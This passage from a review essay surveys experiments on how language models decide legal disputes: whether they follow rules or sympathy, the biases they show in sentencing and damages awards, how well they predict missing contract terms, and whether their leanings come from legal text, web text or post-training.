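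The models responded to the equities of a case whenever they were prompted to. A purchasing agent built on one of them would presumably reject late notice from every supplier under one instruction and excuse the deserving ones under another. The models did not show the intermediate behavior that realists describe, in which a judge sets out to apply the law but sympathy affects the result anyway.

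Katz and Zamir found two prompts that somewhat reduced the models' formalism. One told the model to consider sympathy for the litigants, and its effect mostly shows that models follow instructions. The other asked the model to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding the case itself. This result suggests the models had learned that judges bend rules but did not act on that knowledge when they decided cases themselves.

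Pretraining also teaches models to predict, so a prediction prompt may bring a model closer to what it learned then, before developers rewarded it for following instructions. That would suggest that models absorbed extra-legal factors in pretraining and that later training suppressed their influence. But the models may equally have learned about these factors from commentary that openly describes judges bending rules. Even when predicting, the models also remained far more rigid than people. Either they underestimated how much judges bend rules, or they learned from the opinions that judges bend them very little, as Posner's account of the "official story" would suggest.

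The models' decisions also varied far less than people's did. Katz and Zamir treat that consistency as generally a virtue, though one with shortcomings. One drawback is that any leaning a model has will apply in every case it decides, whereas on a court of fifty judges, one judge's sympathy for small suppliers may offset another's impatience with them.

### Parties, victims and prestige

The largest study on the other side is *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025). It starts from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and lists 65 attributes that should not affect a sentence, with 161 possible values in total. Some attributes describe the defendant or victim, such as sex, age, ethnicity and education. Others describe the judge, prosecutor or defense lawyer. The rest concern procedure, such as the level of the court, whether the trial was broadcast online, and whether the defendant asked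 for a judge to step aside.

For each attribute, the team found the sentence in the judgment that revealed it and replaced only that sentence, producing 177,100 versions. Sixteen models then sentenced the defendants, seeing each version in a separate query. The team dropped combinations of attribute and crime in which the attribute could legitimately matter. For example, they did not test the effect of occupation in bribery cases, because taking bribes may depend on holding an office.

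To separate a consistent leaning from random variation, they estimated, for each attribute,

ln(months in prison + 1) = constant + α × (attribute changed) + (adjustment for the individual case) + error

Because the estimate adjusts for the individual case, it compares each judgment only with altered versions of itself. The number α then measures the model's leaning. If α were 0.05 for some group of defendants, the model would give them sentences about 5% longer, which adds roughly two months to a three-year term.

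Hu and colleagues found biases in every model and call the unfairness severe. The biases were strongest on demographic attributes, and slightly stronger on procedural attributes than on those connected with the crime. With about a thousand judgments behind each comparison, a regression can detect shifts too small to matter much to a defendant, so the number of significant biases is a poor guide to their effect on time served. The 161 values also give 96 comparisons per model, or 1,536 across all sixteen. About 77 of these would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and Hu and colleagues used several further statistical checks to guard against this.

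They found that models whose sentences came closer to those of the real judges also showed more bias. This would be expected if the judges' sentences depended partly on extra-legal factors and the more accurate models had learned that dependence. Another possible, less interesting explanation is that some models respond more to the details of a case than others. A model that gives nearly everyone a similar sentence will be both inaccurate and unbiased, so a more responsive model may gain accuracy from the relevant details and bias from the others.

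Hu and colleagues also point out that a model could acquire a bias that no judge had. Higher courts hear more serious crimes, so they tend to impose longer sentences. A model that learns from their judgments may then add months to a sentence merely because the text names a higher court, although the judges were responding to the crime.

Sierra Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested fewer factors but reported the size of each effect. In one scenario, employees sued a company for discrimination, and the versions differed only in whether the company was ordinary or prestigious. Each figure below averages ten or fewer valid runs.

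| Model | Award against ordinary company | Award against prestigious company | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | $12.5 million | $24.8 million | 2.0 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | $13.9 million | $21.8 million | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $11.9 million | $25.1 million | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $8.5 million | $17.2 million | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $24.3 million | $74.5 million | 3.1 |

An earlier analysis of cases found a human ratio of about 3, so every model shifted in the same direction as humans, most of them by less. Awards varied widely between runs. Gemini's ranged from $20 million to $325 million, so its ratio could easily change if the test were repeated. Prestige may also be legally relevant here, because employees of a famous bank probably lose higher salaries, and a court that awards punitive damages may consider what the defendant can afford.

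Sierra Liu's other status tests gave smaller effects. DeepSeek gave a doctor who embezzled from patients a sentence about a year longer than a receptionist who did the same. For the other models that answered, the gap was about three months or less, with some harsher on the doctor and others on the receptionist. Changing an expert witness's university from Ohio State to Yale lowered the models' rated likelihood of a death sentence by 0.1 to 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.5 points in people. The remaining tests concern victims. Models rated a student's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale if a classmate had broken her iPad, compared with about 0.5 points in people. That scenario involved no court decision, so the result shows that models view victims generously, but not whether this would affect a ruling.

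Emotional appeals can also hurt the person who makes them. Wu (2026, *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*) had 20 models play jurors in controversial American criminal cases, and collected 432,000 decisions while keeping each case fixed and varying the defendant's background and courtroom statement. Emotional statements could make the verdict more severe, possibly because the simulated jurors treated emotion as a sign of guilt or inconsistency. If sympathy helps some defendants and harms others, an experiment that averages over them could find no effect.

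The political outlook that Wu assigned to each juror also strongly affected severity. As with the profiles of Supreme Court justices, the prompt supplied that outlook, so the result shows that models can play a partisan convincingly, but not how they behave when they aren't asked to.

### The order of evidence and the skill of the advocate

Some irrelevant influences are unrelated to who the parties are. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one part suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence. They reversed the order of the parts in half the trials. They also varied whether the model rated the defendant's guilt both after the first part and at the end, or only at the end. The final rating ran from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty).

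In the original experiment, Polish legal professionals and laypeople gave higher guilt ratings when the incriminating part came last. GPT-4o's ratings also depended substantially on order. Giving an intermediate rating also shifted its final rating, though in a different pattern from that seen in humans. GPT-5.2 showed the same tendencies more weakly. Prompts that stressed legal expertise, careful deliberation or explicit justification did not reliably remove these tendencies in either model.

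GPT-4o probably did not learn this from case law, because opinions rarely record the order in which a judge took in the evidence. The effect may come from how models process long texts. So when an irrelevant feature changes a model's ruling, the change may resemble human bias but have a different cause.

It is unclear how much influence an advocate can have on a decision before it becomes improper. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, observe that a judge who cannot be persuaded has denied the parties a hearing, but that always siding with the better speaker is not judging the case. To find where models stand between these failures, they have stronger and weaker models write arguments for each side of a dispute and other models decide it, and they measure how often the decision changes with the quality of the advocate.

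Suttle and Lillis use 15 real appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, and at least one judge dissented in every case. A dissent indicates that competent lawyers disagreed, so the cases have no agreed correct answer. They cite earlier findings that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade, and that models are easier to persuade on subjective questions than on factual ones. They therefore thought models might be easier to persuade about Irish law, which probably appears less in training data, than about American law.

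A party's status can affect a model's decisions through the quality of its advocacy. A large supplier can pay for a better brief than a small one, so a model that responds to the quality of the brief will rule for large suppliers more often, even if it never responds to size itself. Swapping the parties' names would not detect this effect.

### Why the experiments disagree

The same models were influenced by extra-legal factors in some tests and not in others, so differences between models cannot be the main explanation for the mixed results. GPT-4o disregarded sympathy in the war-crimes appeal but was sensitive to the order of evidence in the Polish cases. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ignored justice when Katz and Zamir told them to follow the law, but gave prestigious companies much larger penalties when Sierra Liu asked them to set an amount.

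The tasks differ in how much the law leaves open, and this probably explains more than anything else. The choice-of-law case had an expected answer, the war-crimes appeal had a precedent, and Katz and Zamir's vignettes had a rule. By contrast, no rule tells a court that discrimination is worth $12 million and not $25 million, and criminal codes usually give a range of sentences. A small leaning can have no visible effect in the first group and a clear one in the second. Suppose that a model's decisions follow

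log-odds of ruling for the supplier = L + 0.5 × S

where the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, L is the strength of the supplier's legal case, and S is 1 for a sympathetic supplier and 0 for any other. The leaning, 0.5, is the same in every case.

| The supplier's legal case | Chance of winning, unsympathetic | Chance of winning, sympathetic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong (L = 5) | 99.3% | 99.6% | 0.3 points |
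| Fairly strong (L = 2) | 88.1% | 92.4% | 4.3 points |
| Evenly balanced (L = 0) | 50.0% | 62.2% | 12.2 points |

A researcher would need about 250 rulings on each version of the balanced case to detect the leaning reliably, and about 12,000 on each version of the very strong case. With only a few hundred rulings on cases where the law is clear, this model would appear to decide purely on the law.

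The form of the answer also affects how much influence a study finds. A leaning changes a ruling to affirm or reverse only if it is strong enough to switch the outcome, but it can slightly shift a prison term in months or an award in dollars in every case. Studies that ask for numbers will therefore find more influence, even if the models' leanings are identical.

Instructions explain another part of the conflict. Katz and Zamir used a one-sentence instruction to switch the models between following the law and doing justice, and Wu assigned the jurors a political outlook. An instruction to apply a rule gives a model a reason to set sympathy aside, while a request for fair damages does not.

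There is little evidence that models ignore extra-legal factors when the manipulation is conspicuous. They might do so because developers train them to avoid obvious prejudice, and a war criminal with a touching life story may look like a test. But Hu and colleagues found the strongest bias on demographic attributes, where developers have presumably tried hardest to prevent it, although each attribute took up only about a line of a long judgment. Katz and Zamir's models became less formalist when the prompt drew attention to sympathy. A study that varied the prominence of the same fact in the same case would test this better than comparisons between studies.

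The evidence about newer models is divided. GPT-5.2 was steadier than GPT-4o in the Polish cases, and Posner and Saran see a trend towards strict formalism, but Hu and colleagues found no significant relation between a model's release date or size and its fairness. The models they studied date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may also have become better at finding the right answer where one exists, without becoming less biased in cases that have no right answer.

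### A test that varies the law as well as the party

No experiment described here varies both the clarity of the law and the identity of the party while holding the rest of the case fixed, though that comparison is the most likely to settle the conflict. The late-notice dispute could be adapted to test this. In the clear version, the buyer has always insisted on the ten-day deadline. In the open version, the buyer once accepted a late notice without comment, which may or may not amount to a waiver. In each version, the supplier is either a struggling family firm or a subsidiary of a large corporation, a difference to which the law gives no weight.

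The researcher would write several hundred such disputes, each with new facts, so that models could not recall the answers and no single story could determine the result. Lawyers who did not know the study's purpose would confirm that the supplier's size was irrelevant and rate how open each case was to either outcome. The model would decide every version in a separate session, and in some versions would also set the sum owed. The researcher would vary the instructions, asking the model to decide the case, apply the contract strictly, or predict what a court would do.

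If small suppliers gained nothing in the open cases, to within two or three points, Posner would be right that such a model is a formalist, at least about this factor. If they gained in the open cases but not in the clear ones, the published experiments would have found formalism largely because the law in them was clear. If they gained only under the prediction instruction, the model would have detected the factor but not used it in its own rulings. Rulings that changed often but favored neither group would indicate instability, which needs a different remedy.

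Judges should decide a sample of the same disputes. Holste and Spamann (2025) argue in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* that only fairly realistic experiments with real judges plausibly carry over to courts, because laypeople behave very differently from judges in specifically legal tasks. They also warn against using extra-legal factors to explain whatever the law does not, since unmeasured legal considerations could explain it just as well. Detecting a 12-point gap with one ruling per judge would take about 500 judges, more than took part in any of the experiments above, though each judge could decide several disputes.

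## Whether models have learned ordinary fairness judgments and typical deals

Most of the experiments on sympathy cast the model as a judge and gave it a rule or precedent to apply. Much of the law gives judges less guidance. People who cause accidents are liable if they failed to take reasonable care, but no rule specifies how much care that is. When a contract doesn't cover the point in dispute, a court may have to supply a term. A realist would expect a judge's sense of fairness and feel for familiar situations to matter most in such cases. Experiments on both suggest that models know a good deal about what ordinary people find reasonable and what commercial contracts usually contain.

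### Language models in place of survey participants

Arbel repeated three published studies of lay judgment about negligence, consent and contract terms, using language models instead of people. Arbel tested up to eight models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, and collected nearly 10,000 simulated decisions.

Asking a model directly what counts as reasonable care would show little, because it might repeat a textbook or give the answer the questioner seems to want. Arbel therefore ran each decision in a separate session with one randomly assigned version of the story, so the model had no second version to compare and less opportunity to tailor its answer to the questioner.

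Arbel then looked at the differences between versions rather than the scores themselves. If a model has learned from case law that shopkeepers ought to salt icy steps, its scores rise by about the same amount on every version of a story about icy steps, so the effect cancels out when Arbel subtracts one average from another.

Arbel accepts that some leakage is possible despite these precautions. All three studies were in print by 2021, so a model might recognize a story from a single version and remember how people responded to it. But a model that was reciting the published results should have come closer to them than most of these models did. A reader may also guess the purpose of a short story from a detail, such as a statement that 90% of people take a certain precaution, but the human participants had the same clue.

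### Custom and cost in negligence

The negligence study, by Christopher Jaeger, is the most useful of the three, because legal textbooks and ordinary people rank the relevant facts differently. The textbooks put cost first. Under a formula that Judge Learned Hand made famous, it is careless to omit a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss the accident would cause. A shop that could prevent a 1% chance of a $20,000 injury by buying a $50 mat should buy the mat, because 1% of $20,000 is $200. What other shops do is evidence of reasonable care, but a court can still find that a whole trade has been careless.

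Jaeger's 99 participants read four accident stories in which someone had failed to take a precaution. Jaeger varied whether 90% or 10% of people took that precaution, and whether its cost was low or high. Participants said whether the person had been negligent and how confident they were, and Jaeger combined the two answers into a negligence score on a 21-point scale. Arbel gave the same stories to seven models. The table shows how many points the negligence score rose.

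| Who judged | When the precaution is common | When the precaution is cheap | Cost effect as a share of custom effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.98 | 1.1 | 22% |
| Models playing an ordinary person | 9.71 | 4.41 | 45% |
| Models with no assigned role | 8.50 | 6.75 | 79% |

In people, the effect of cost was small enough to be due to chance. When the models played ordinary people, custom also affected their judgments more than cost did in six of the seven models, all except Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arbel concludes that the models learned from the way people talk about carelessness, since a model that had only memorized doctrine would have given cost more weight than custom.

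The models reproduced the sizes of the effects much less accurately than their order. When playing ordinary people, they reacted about twice as strongly as humans to custom and four times as strongly to cost. Mistral Medium came closest overall, with effects of 7.42 and 1.69 points. Arbel advises using such simulations to find out what tends to matter to people, but not how much it matters.

Arbel gives too little attention to the last row of the table. To make a model play an ordinary person, Arbel began the session with a persona, a description of an invented individual, and the model had to answer with that person's knowledge and beliefs. One persona was a 61-year-old Hispanic woman who owns her home, has a high-school education and leans Democratic. Without a persona, the models gave cost nearly as much weight as custom. Arbel suggests that the models may have learned from doctrinal sources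 that cost ought to matter. Another possibility is that people do care about cost and Jaeger's study was too small to show it. If the first explanation is right, a model without a persona combines lay opinion with textbook doctrine, and adding a persona brings out the lay opinion. Most people who consult a chatbot about a legal problem don't give it a persona, so they would get the combination.

### Lies and hidden fees

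In Roseanna Sommers's consent study, a customer buys something he doesn't want in order to earn reward points for a trip. In one version, the clerk lies about the product, calling it a bicycle when it is a camera. In the other, the clerk describes the product correctly but lies about the points. People rated the lie about the points as more important to the customer (6.31 on a seven-point scale, against 5.46 for the lie about the product). Yet they thought he had consented more fully when the clerk lied about the points (4.72 against 3.68).

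The models reproduced this combination. They rated the importance of the two lies at 6.41 and 5.00, and the customer's consent at 2.42 and 2.08. On each question, seven of the eight models' ratings differed between the two lies in the same direction as people's. But the models rated consent low in both versions, and the difference in consent between the versions was only a third as large as it was for people. Arbel speculates that post-training makes models less likely to say that a deceived person consented.

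Arbel presents this pattern as contrary to the legal doctrine that a lie about something important to the victim undermines consent. But courts have long distinguished fraud about the basic nature of a transaction, which can make an agreement void from the start, from fraud that only persuades someone to enter it, which usually leaves the agreement in force until the victim cancels it. A model could therefore have learned from law books that a lie about the product does more to undermine consent. So this result is weaker evidence that models learned from everyday talk than the negligence study is.

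Sommers and Meirav Furth-Matzkin ran the third study, in which a company promises a consumer, orally and in a flyer, that there are no fees. The small print allows a $2.99 charge each time the company processes a payment. Laypeople and legally trained respondents rated how much the consumer had consented, how fair the fee was and how likely a court was to enforce it. Both groups gave enforcement the highest rating and fairness the lowest, but laypeople were more likely than legally trained respondents to think a court would enforce the fee.

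All eight models produced the same order. Since laypeople and lawyers share that order, it can't show which group the models resemble. Arbel therefore also measured how far each model's average ratings were from those of each group:

distance = √[(difference in consent)² + (difference in fairness)² + (difference in enforcement)²]

With personas, five of the eight models were closer to laypeople, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium were closer to the legally trained group. Chance could easily produce a five-to-three split. Adding the personas moved six of the eight models towards the lay ratings, which fits the negligence results, though the change was only about a third of a point on each question.

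### Predicting a missing contract term

Llewellyn's situation sense includes knowing what usually happens in a given kind of deal. Arbel and Hoffman tested something close to this. They took three real contracts from court files and hid one negotiated clause in each. For each contract, they invented a dispute that the hidden clause would settle, showed readers the rest of the contract, and asked them to choose among four outcomes. Because Arbel and Hoffman knew what the parties had signed, they could mark the answers right or wrong, which is seldom possible in research on legal interpretation.

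One contract was between a Chicago rapper and the agency that arranged his concert in Europe. In the invented dispute, the performer was injured in a fall and cancelled the show. The masked clause let the agency keep its commission even if the show did not take place, unless the agency's gross negligence was the cause. The second contract was between an injured worker and his lawyers, and the dispute arose when he settled with his employer without telling them. In the third, a drinks company told its supplier to expect an order for about 110,000 extra bottles and later refused to take them.

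Guessing would give the right answer 25% of the time. The 465 lay readers were right 55% of the time, and the 48 lawyers and judges 59%. Six models averaged 88%, ranging from 70% for GLM 5.1 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. A follow-up question was about a detail of the masked clause, such as when the agency would lose its commission. Models answered both questions correctly 54% of the time and people about 26%, compared with about 6% for guessing.

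Lawyers did worse than lay readers on the question about the bottles. Most of the lawyers who got it wrong thought the drinks company owed money only for signed purchase orders. That was a sensible guess, and probably the usual arrangement in the trade, but these parties had agreed that a forecast was enough. Arbel and Hoffman cite Llewellyn's situation types and describe expertise as a form of pattern matching, which helps experts read typical deals but misleads them when a deal is unusual.

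The models made a comparable mistake about the same contract. In all 84 runs where they correctly said that the drinks company had to pay, they got the price wrong. In 81 of those runs, they chose the price listed in the contract's first section, but the masked clause allowed the supplier to charge either the current market price or the cost of materials plus storage.

### How much the models took from the contract

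A model can predict a missing clause from the surrounding text or from its knowledge of similar deals. To separate the two, Arbel and Hoffman rewrote each contract so that it favored the other side, leaving the questions and answer options unchanged. The models' accuracy fell to 60%. In another test, the models saw only the contract's title and the dispute, and their accuracy was still 68%.

The result with no contract matches Arbel and Hoffman's estimate that general expectations about deals account for about two-thirds of the models' success, if one counts only success above the 25% that guessing would achieve:

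(68 − 25) / (88 − 25) ≈ 0.68

That average combines very different results. Without the contract, accuracy on the concert dispute dropped almost to the level of guessing, but accuracy on the other two did not drop at all. The share from general expectations was therefore close to zero for the concert dispute and about 100% for the other two, so a different set of three contracts could have given quite a different average.

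Arbel and Hoffman repeated the masking test on 119 commercial contracts that companies had filed with the US securities regulator, most of them in 2026. The models were right 87% of the time. Memory of the documents can't explain that accuracy, at least for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their training ended in August 2025, before companies filed 112 of the contracts, and both did as well on those 112 as on the whole set.

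Accuracy depended heavily on how standard the contract was. It was 98% for promissory notes, which are largely boilerplate, and 61% for promises to cover another party's losses, which the parties tend to negotiate. Arbel and Hoffman also had a model classify each masked clause by whether it followed the usual legal or market term. The six models were right on 93.6% of the clauses that followed it and 59.8% of those that departed from it. Arbel and Hoffman treat the classification as suggestive because expert reviewers might disagree about it.

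A model that always predicted the standard term would get almost none of the unusual clauses right, so these models were clearly using the text as well. Arbel and Hoffman add that 60% on unusual terms is still higher than the score of every human group they tested. But people saw only the three original contracts, not the reversed versions or the 119 filings, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

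The models also tended to err on the same contracts. All six got the same five contracts wrong, and in each the masked clause reversed a conventional term. On two of these, all six chose the same wrong answer. Agreement among models is therefore poor evidence that they have understood an unusual deal, which weakens the case for a clause naming a panel of models to fill a contract's gaps.

In a further test on 145 contracts, models gave yes-or-no answers about which side should win a dispute. On the disputes that other models mostly got wrong without seeing the contract, adding the contract raised accuracy from 26% to 49%. The text evidently corrected many mistaken expectations, but accuracy was still only about what random guessing would achieve.

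### Whether legal text taught them this

These experiments show what models have learned but not from which texts, because none of them compared models trained on different texts. The negligence study gives some reason to suspect non-legal texts, since legal textbooks rank cost above custom. But judicial opinions often recount testimony about what is normal in a trade, and they report the verdicts of juries, who are laypeople. A model could perhaps have learned from opinions alone that juries punish people who skip a common precaution. Arbel recommends comparing models before and after post-training, which would at least show how much of the pattern was there beforehand.

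Legal text is a much more likely source for what models have learned about typical deals. The legal corpus includes contracts, and public filings contain many similar promissory notes and loan agreements. But contracts don't show how judges react when a deal goes wrong, which is half of what Llewellyn meant by a situation type. Arbel and Hoffman tested models only on the usual terms. A model might have learned that merchants normally settle a three-day delay with a small discount and still rule for the cannery because the contract made time of the essence.

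It is also doubtful that these factors are extra-legal. Juries in negligence cases may consider what other people do, and American courts are supposed to supply a reasonable term when a contract lacks an essential one. A model that relies on custom or on the usual term is therefore using grounds the law allows, though it may give them the wrong weight. Even if legal text did teach the models to weigh custom heavily, they would not necessarily have absorbed an extra-legal factor.

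Arbel's stories did not vary any factor the law tells a judge to ignore, such as a party's likeability or race. Arbel and Hoffman varied one in a separate branch of their experiment, describing the injured performer either as a progressive hip-hop artist or as a country singer whose songs play at Republican rallies. They were testing whether sharing a party's politics changes how people and models read a contract. The results did not fit their hypothesis, and they have left the subject to another paper.

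### Answering as a layperson and as a judge

These results can be reconciled with the experiments in which models acting as judges followed the law and ignored sympathy. Most of those experiments had a rule that pointed to one answer. No such rule settles a question about reasonable care, so even the strictest formalist needs some idea of how people normally behave. Laypeople can also be formalists. Those in the hidden-fee study found the charge unfair but still expected a court to enforce it, more so than respondents with legal training did. A model that gives the same answer therefore resembles both the public and a strict judge.

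The assigned role probably explains some of the rest. Arbel's personas made models give less weight to cost, and Katz and Zamir could switch models between law and justice with one sentence. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked models about reasonableness without giving them a persona, but told them to imagine judging "in a legal setting for a legal purpose".

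Patel and colleagues asked 25 questions about what amount would be reasonable, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home. Twenty-six models answered each question 20 times. About half of the 500 human participants answered the same questions, while the rest gave the ideal amount. The models' typical answers mostly fell within the range of human answers but varied much less than those did. On the landlord question, nearly every model answer was 24 hours. Patel and colleagues point out that the models were treating a flexible standard as a fixed rule.

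Patel and colleagues also found signs that models favor governments and corporations. The median person would let the government detain an immigrant for 10 days before deportation, while the median model answer was 90 days. People thought an employer could reasonably stop a former employee from working for competitors for 6 months, while the models' answer was 12 months. The researchers present these leanings as preliminary because they did not design the questions to detect them.

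Some of the answers may reflect knowledge of the law more than a policy leaning. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to deport a person after a final order, and several states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice. Patel and colleagues think it unlikely that answers to such questions appear in the training data, but these two figures are in statutes. A model that knows the statute may give its figure instead of an opinion, especially when the prompt mentions a legal purpose, whereas a person who doesn't know it gives an opinion. Knowledge of statutes can't explain the answers about what share of its profits a carmaker should spend on extra safety features, because no statute sets that share. The median model answer was 5%, against 15% for people.

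Across all 25 questions, Patel and colleagues found that the models' answers were slightly closer to those of laypeople who were male, white, over 44 or graduates. On a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, the average was 0.702 for white respondents and 0.686 for others. They report these differences as statistically significant, but they ran the tests on thousands of simulated pairings. With that many pairings, even a trivial difference can be significant, so the small size of the gaps is more informative.

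None of these studies asked the same model to respond to the same story both as an ordinary person and as a judge. The judge experiments also differ from the lay ones in their facts, answer format and clarity of the law, and any of these could produce a difference in results that looks like an effect of the role.

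## Whether the leanings come from legal text, other text or later training

The models that favored employers in Patel and colleagues' study might have picked up that leaning from court opinions, business news, or whatever their developers rewarded in post-training. People who attribute models' leanings to the wider internet and post-training would expect court opinions to matter little. Testing that requires knowing roughly how much legal text models are trained on, and whether their answers change when that text or the post-training changes.

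### How much of the training text is legal

Most leading developers do not publish what their corpora contain, so the available counts come from open ones. *The Pile* (2021) describes a corpus used to train many early open models. The corpus includes court opinions from CourtListener, a free online archive, but not the archive's dockets or its information about judges. The training data would therefore include a judge's name wherever an opinion prints it, but a model would have to learn from other text who appointed that judge. *SILO Language Models* (2023) puts legal text at 30.8 billion tokens, or 9.3% of the Pile. That category includes patents, so the share of judicial opinions is lower.

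*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger corpus of public domain and openly licensed text. Its legal material includes 40 million pages of American court decisions from the past 365 years, 900,000 further cases from 479 courts, federal regulations, patents back to 1782 and British parliamentary debates. Copyright makes opinions easier to include than briefs, because federal judges' opinions are in the public domain and law firms' briefs usually are not.

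Legal text is a mixed category. *Pile of Law* (2022) collects about 30 billion tokens, including congressional hearings, law-school casebooks, bar exam outlines and posts from Reddit's legal advice forums. The Reddit posts supply about 54 million tokens and the casebooks about 13 million. A model could therefore learn lay ideas of fairness from a corpus labeled "legal".

Recent models learn mostly from web pages, where the share of legal text is harder to establish. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) note in *Organize the Web* that some web corpora of several trillion tokens come with no summary of their contents. They also found that the filters developers use to select good pages change the mix of subjects, so two developers who filter the same pages differently may end up with different amounts of law. The whole Pile of Law would be about 1% of the size of Dolma, an open corpus of about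 3 trillion tokens from the Allen Institute for AI.

A type of text can be a small share of a model's training text overall but a large share of the training text on one subject. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that documents closely matching Chinese state-coordinated news made up 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of a large open corpus, but as much as 24% of the documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions. Court opinions may likewise make up a large share of the training text on late notice.

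### Supreme Court questions and the corpora behind the answers

Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, compared models with their training text on legal questions. They started with a survey in which political scientists had described the issues in 32 US Supreme Court cases in plain language and asked at least 1,500 people about each. One question was whether states could prohibit in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Court had ruled that they could not, and 77% of Republicans but 29% of Democrats agreed.

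Xu and colleagues put the same questions to eight models, 30 times each with varied wording, and recorded how often each model sided with the Court. They then searched five open corpora for documents containing keywords from each case, such as "lethal injection" or the names of the parties. Llama 3 70B, one of the eight models, rated each document from 1 to 5 for how strongly it supported the Court's decision, and the average rating served as the corpus's position on that case. They then calculated the correlation between the models' positions and the corpora's positions across the 32 cases, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean no linear relation.

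Only the two versions of OLMo, the Allen Institute's open model, were trained on exactly the corpus that Xu and colleagues searched, Dolma. Their answers correlated with it at 0.57 and 0.63. Most models' answers did not track public opinion. The exceptions were T0, an older model whose answers correlated with those of the public as a whole, and Llama 3 70B, whose answers correlated with those of Democrats at 0.48. Llama's answers also correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, the closest open substitute for its own training corpus, and the difference between 0.48 and 0.53 could easily be due to chance.

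A correlation of 0.63 means that Dolma's positions account for about 40% of the variation in OLMo's answers. With 32 cases, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.36 to 0.80. The match is also doubtful evidence of where OLMo got its views, because six of the eight models correlated with Dolma, RedPajama and a third web corpus, OSCAR, whatever text they were trained on. The three corpora closely resemble each other on these cases, so a model that matches one tends to match all three.

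Using Llama as the rater adds another doubt. Its ratings agreed fairly well with a human's (rank correlation 0.68), but if it rated ambiguous documents as closer to its own leaning than they are, the corpora would appear to share the leanings of Llama and similar models.

The study also provides little evidence about judicial opinions in particular. Xu and colleagues searched whole corpora and kept only documents of fewer than 4,000 words, a limit that many full Supreme Court opinions exceed. For a case about religion and gay adoption, 113 documents in Dolma matched the keywords. Their average length was about 11,000 words, and only 59 were short enough to keep. The example they print, for a case on handgun bans, is an article about gun sales under President Obama. If OLMo learned its positions from Dolma, it may have learned them from news articles.

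Xu and colleagues found no significant link between OLMo's answers and its post-training data, but they had little chance of finding one. Only 15 of the 32 cases had matching documents in one post-training dataset, and only 10 did in the other. With 10 cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a link as strong as the one with Dolma.

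*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) covers post-training more thoroughly, but for politics in general rather than law. It compares three families of open models, chosen because their pretraining corpora barely overlap, on eight issues, including migration and social welfare. The average correlation between a model's positions and those in its training data was 0.88. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already above 0.9 after pretraining, and the model's positions leaned the same way before and after post-training.

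That suggests political leanings start in pretraining, but it does not rule out a contribution from post-training. Left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones in the pretraining corpora, and 4.5 and 6.3 times as common in the two post-training datasets, although a smaller share of the post-training documents was political. Because both stages lean the same way, a correlation cannot show how much each contributed. The four pretraining corpora also correlated with each other at 0.96 on average, so almost any of them would have predicted the leanings of almost any of the models. Ceron and colleagues say their results do not establish that changing the data would change the model.

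### Identical facts and opposite advice

The leading commercial models give very different advice about breach of contract. Rizner and Matthew Krzus collected 158,388 decisions from five systems on whether to break a contract for a better offer when damages would fully compensate the other side. OpenAI's GPT-5 advised breach every time, a Gemini Pro model 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Every model correctly calculated that breach became profitable at about $2,001, so arithmetic errors don't explain the differences.

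The law mostly lets the parties choose whether to perform a contract or break it, though a court would order whoever broke it to pay damages. Oliver Wendell Holmes, the judge whose work inspired many of the legal realists, thought a contractual duty was only a prediction that one must pay damages if one broke the contract. A model that refuses to recommend breach is therefore adding a moral view that contract law does not require.

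If the five systems were trained on much the same case law, post-training is the obvious explanation for the spread. Telling a model to act as the client's attorney raised the rate of advice to breach by 24.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and lowered it by 21 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also suggests that post-training matters. If the word "attorney" mainly led each model to draw on the same body of legal writing, both rates would probably have moved in the same direction.

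Shared text may better explain what the models had in common. Adding a clause that fixed the damages for breach in advance made the models more willing to advise breach, by 8.9 points on average. Tess Wilkinson-Ryan had earlier found the same tendency in people. The models may have learned it from the way people write about contracts, or from Wilkinson-Ryan's article.

The range from 3.9% to 100% probably overstates how far apart the models' leanings are. In the experiment, the models chose between two options on nearly identical facts. If its developer has trained it to answer consistently, a model can recommend breach almost every time with only a mild preference for it, or almost never with only a mild preference against it.

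Models also differ on matters beyond contracts. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) tested models from most of the major developers with a questionnaire from moral psychology. The models relied on different moral concerns from one another and from a nationally representative sample of people, and the differences grew as models became more capable. More capable models have generally been trained on more of the same internet text, so if that text determined their values, one might expect them to converge.

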